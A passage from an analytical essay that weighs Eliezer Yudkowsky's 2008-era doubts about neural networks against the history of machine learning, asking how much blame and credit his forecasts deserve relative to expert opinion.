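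Pope gives a later example, from an argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether complicated ideas work on the first try. Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method of training AI to produce images, had not worked on the first try. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within a day. A defender of Yudkowsky replied in the comments that many people were rumoured to have tried similar ideas before Goodfellow and failed.

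Yudkowsky was writing about the individual builder, but his readers wanted to know whether anyone in the field would succeed. If the rumour is true, the maxim may be good advice for a builder and still be a poor way to answer the readers' question. Suppose 100 groups each try a different design they don't fully understand, each with an independent 3% chance of success. Each group should expect to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

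Defenders of the argument have responded in two ways. The first response is that gradient descent, rather than any person, builds today's networks, and that it needs enormous amounts of data and computing to do so. This supports the claim that building without understanding is inefficient, but a forecast of failure also requires a reason to think that nobody will ever have enough data and computing. The second response is that some of the people who built deep learning did understand how intelligence works. They certainly understood a lot about training, but if any success counts as proof that the builder understood intelligence, no result could show the theory to be wrong.

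Researchers who admired theoretical guarantees held a weaker version of Yudkowsky's view, preferring a method with a theorem behind it, other things being equal. But SVM users, like neural network users, did not know in advance whether their classifier would work on a new problem, so they trained it and measured the errors. Vapnik's bet against big networks was closer to a forecast, but it was about what people would use.

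The closest claim in the field to Yudkowsky's argument came from Geman and colleagues, who wrote in 1992 that designers had to build knowledge of the task into networks for perception. But they also said that training examples could take the place of that knowledge, so later researchers could see where the forecast went wrong. Yudkowsky's argument included no such quantity, so no experiment in 2008 could have shown how close it was to failing.

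### Ranking classifiers and predicting general intelligence

Most machine learning researchers wanted to know which method would make the fewest errors on a given set of data, and how much time and effort it would take. They were not discussing general intelligence. Two people could fully accept the 2008 ranking by Caruana and colleagues and still disagree about whether networks would lead to general intelligence, with one putting the chance at 1% and the other at 50%.

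The field had no settled judgment for Yudkowsky to borrow on whether neural networks were a good route to general intelligence. An incentive he described in 2010 helps explain why. Academics who feared for their reputations avoided talking about general AI, which left the subject to small companies and enthusiasts. Yudkowsky could infer from the field that neural networks were out of fashion, but he concluded on his own that they were a poor route to general intelligence.

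A few researchers did address the larger question, notably Bengio and LeCun in their 2007 argument against kernel methods. They had an obvious stake in the answer, but gave reasons a critic could check. Yudkowsky did not discuss these reasons in his posts, which were mostly replies to enthusiasts.

### Whether agreement with experts is an excuse

An outsider who takes a technical opinion from experts is usually blameless when the experts turn out to be wrong. Timothy B. Lee, for example, left his Princeton course in 2008 with the impression that neural networks were a backwater, and nobody could reasonably blame him for believing what people who knew the subject had taught him.

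This excuse fits Yudkowsky less well, because he set out to teach people to think for themselves. His post on thinking "outside the box" is about people who repeat a familiar idea and mistake it for their own. By 2007, the view that neural networks were an old disappointment was just as familiar. He may have reached it independently, but his posts do not show that he checked it against Hinton's recent work, which another outsider had found by February 2008.

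Still, even independent thinkers have to rely on experts most of the time, because nobody can investigate every subject. Spending a few days on deep belief networks would have been a strange priority for someone who believed the main problem was a missing theory. Even if he had, he would have found work on small images and film ratings, and researchers who admitted to a good deal of uncertainty. It is fairer to say that he should have been less scornful about a subject he had not followed.

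Using the field's error to excuse Yudkowsky also has a problem. If he took his doubts from researchers, his opinion added nothing to theirs, and a reader who heard the same view from ten researchers and from him should have counted ten opinions, not eleven. If he reached his doubts independently, they deserved separate weight at the time, but the mistake was also his. Comparing his reasons with the researchers' suggests a mixture. His low opinion of the networks' reputation and marketing was largely the common one, but the demand for a theory of intelligence was his own.

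The same rule applies to credit. Yudkowsky deserves little for noticing that neural networks are opaque, which was common knowledge, but he deserves credit for seeing early that opacity would matter much more in a system too powerful for people to correct. During a 2022 debate about how far to trust his estimates of AI risk, one critic argued that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. An opponent replied that people with cleaner records have often made no large claims. Both points apply here. Yudkowsky's writing was valuable even where his answers were poor, because he raised a question that most researchers ignored, but raising it did not make him a good judge of which methods would work.
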